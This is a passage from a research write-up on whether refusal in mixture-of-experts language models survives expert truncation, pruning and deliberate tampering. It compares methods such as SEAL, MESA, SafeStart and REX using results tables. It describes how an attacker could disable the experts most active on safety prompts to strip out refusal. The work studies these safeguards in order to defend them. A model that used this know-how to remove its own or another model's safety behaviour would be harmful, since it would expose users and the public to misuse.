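|---|---|---|---|---|
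| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 → 15.6 | 66.4 → 57.5 | 39.4 → 14.8 | 67.1 → 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 61.3 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 46.8 | 74.2 → 13.8 | 88.1 → 54.9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 → 2.4 | 53.6 → 33.8 | 48.0 → 25.5 | 58.2 → 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.8 → 1.1 | 31.9 → 24.0 | 5.9 → 13.2 | 38.2 → 49.1 |

With all neurons working, SEAL made every model safer and lowered average ability by less than one point. Meng and colleagues did not test over-refusal. Which experts are trained seems to matter as well as the amount of training. When Meng and colleagues trained three routed experts in Qwen1.5-MoE with about the same number of adjustable parameters, compliance with plain requests fell only to 22.2%. It fell to 13.1% with a variant of SEAL that also protects existing safety-related neurons, and to 8.2% when they trained the shared expert together with the three routed ones.

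In the bottom row, the trained Qwen3.5-35B was safer than the original when complete, but less safe once the neurons were removed. Measuring refusal only in the complete model would have missed this. The model's shared expert has only 512 neurons, compared with 5,632 in Qwen1.5-MoE, so it may be too small to compensate for the damage. Meng and colleagues suggest that the training also changed routing or activity that refusal in the routed experts had relied on.

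SEAL might suit truncation better, at least in models such as Qwen1.5-MoE that do not renormalise, because truncation gives their shared expert relatively more weight. But the extra weight would not replace the missing expert, whose loss caused most of the damage to refusal in Qwen1.5-MoE. SEAL also cannot be used on models without a shared expert, including OLMoE, Mixtral and Qwen3-30B.

### Tampering and ordinary compression

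An attacker tries to find and disable the parts of a model that matter most for refusal, while an engineer compressing the model removes parts that seem unimportant on ordinary text, and usually removes far more of them. If a model still refuses after one kind of removal, that therefore doesn't show it would still refuse after the other.

Sun and colleagues tested MESA by disabling experts at random or disabling the five or ten most active on safety prompts. In most cases, MESA stayed safer than both the original model and the *SAFEx* repair. This is good evidence that refusal no longer depends on a few experts. But disabling ten of Qwen3-30B's 6,144 experts is a far smaller change than ordinary truncation or pruning.

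In another experiment, closer to compression, they halved the weight of all routed experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The MESA version still gave safe answers to 93.1% of WildJailbreak prompts, about the same as at full weight. This is encouraging because lost weight was the main reason that truncation weakened refusal in this model. However, halving the weight barely affected the original model either, which went from 43.4% to 40.2%. The test also kept every expert running, so it doesn't show whether refusal would survive the removal of experts.

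*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) tested refusal under ordinary compression in models without separate experts. Its method, Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning, builds on a technique that decides for each input which parts of the weight matrices to leave out. The method first compares the model's response to the prompt with known responses to harmful and harmless prompts. If the prompt looks harmful, the method keeps the parts linked to refusal. Across three models, refusal rates were up to 50% higher than with the original technique, using the same amount of computation.

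A similar rule could be used for skipping experts, but it would miss any jailbreak that the detector classified as harmless. SafeStart protects the start of every answer and needs no detector.

An experiment that gives the trained models the same harmful requests with all their experts and then with fewer is still missing. It should also include XSTest, to check for over-refusal. SEAL (Qwen1.5-MoE), MESA (DeepSeek-V2-Lite) and RASA (OLMoE) cover the three models whose refusal clearly weakened under truncation, and all three teams have released their code, so the experiment would be easy to run.

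### Separable experts

Spreading refusal across experts conflicts with another way of making models easier to prune. During pretraining, *EMO* routes all the tokens in a document to experts from the same pool, so groups of experts specialise in subject areas rather than surface features of the text. The complete model performs as well as a standard one, and a small fraction of its experts remains effective when extracted, so an operator who needs only one subject could delete most of the model.

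When experts are separable, the operator knows what each group does and can prune with less risk to the abilities they want to keep. Separability could also make pruning more likely to remove refusal. If later training placed refusal in its own group, someone who kept only the mathematics group would delete it. If training instead divided refusals by subject, the same person would lose the refusals about fraud, but the remaining model might still be able to write a convincing scam letter.

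By contrast, MESA training increased the overlap between the experts most active in programming and those most active on jailbreaks, many of which were disguised as coding tasks. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the overlap rose to 23%. Someone who kept only the coding experts might therefore keep some refusal behaviour too. But because these experts are now involved in both coding and refusal, removing one ability would also affect the other.

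The experts MESA chooses may also survive frequency-based pruning. MESA favours experts that run fairly often on a mixture of general and safety text, and pruning by frequency on similar text would tend to keep them.

Separability can improve safety when the removable experts contain dangerous knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) presents REX, a method that moves hazardous knowledge into experts that developers can then remove. REX lowered Qwen3.5's score on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons, from 83.2% to 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The model's MMLU score also fell, from 82.4% to 77.2%. RMU, an existing method for erasing knowledge, left Qwen3.5 at 44.1% on WMDP but did not lower its MMLU score. On Gemma 4, RMU did better than REX on both tests.

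If the knowledge is really gone from the model, a failed refusal does less harm. This helps with a narrow subject such as dangerous biology, but not with requests for harassment or fake reviews, which need only ordinary writing skills.

I think the most promising compromise is to keep abilities in separable routed experts and train refusal into a shared expert that every pruned version retains. No one seems to have built such a model. The results for Qwen3.5-35B suggest that the shared expert would have to be fairly large, which would add computation for every token and offset part of the saving from skipping experts.
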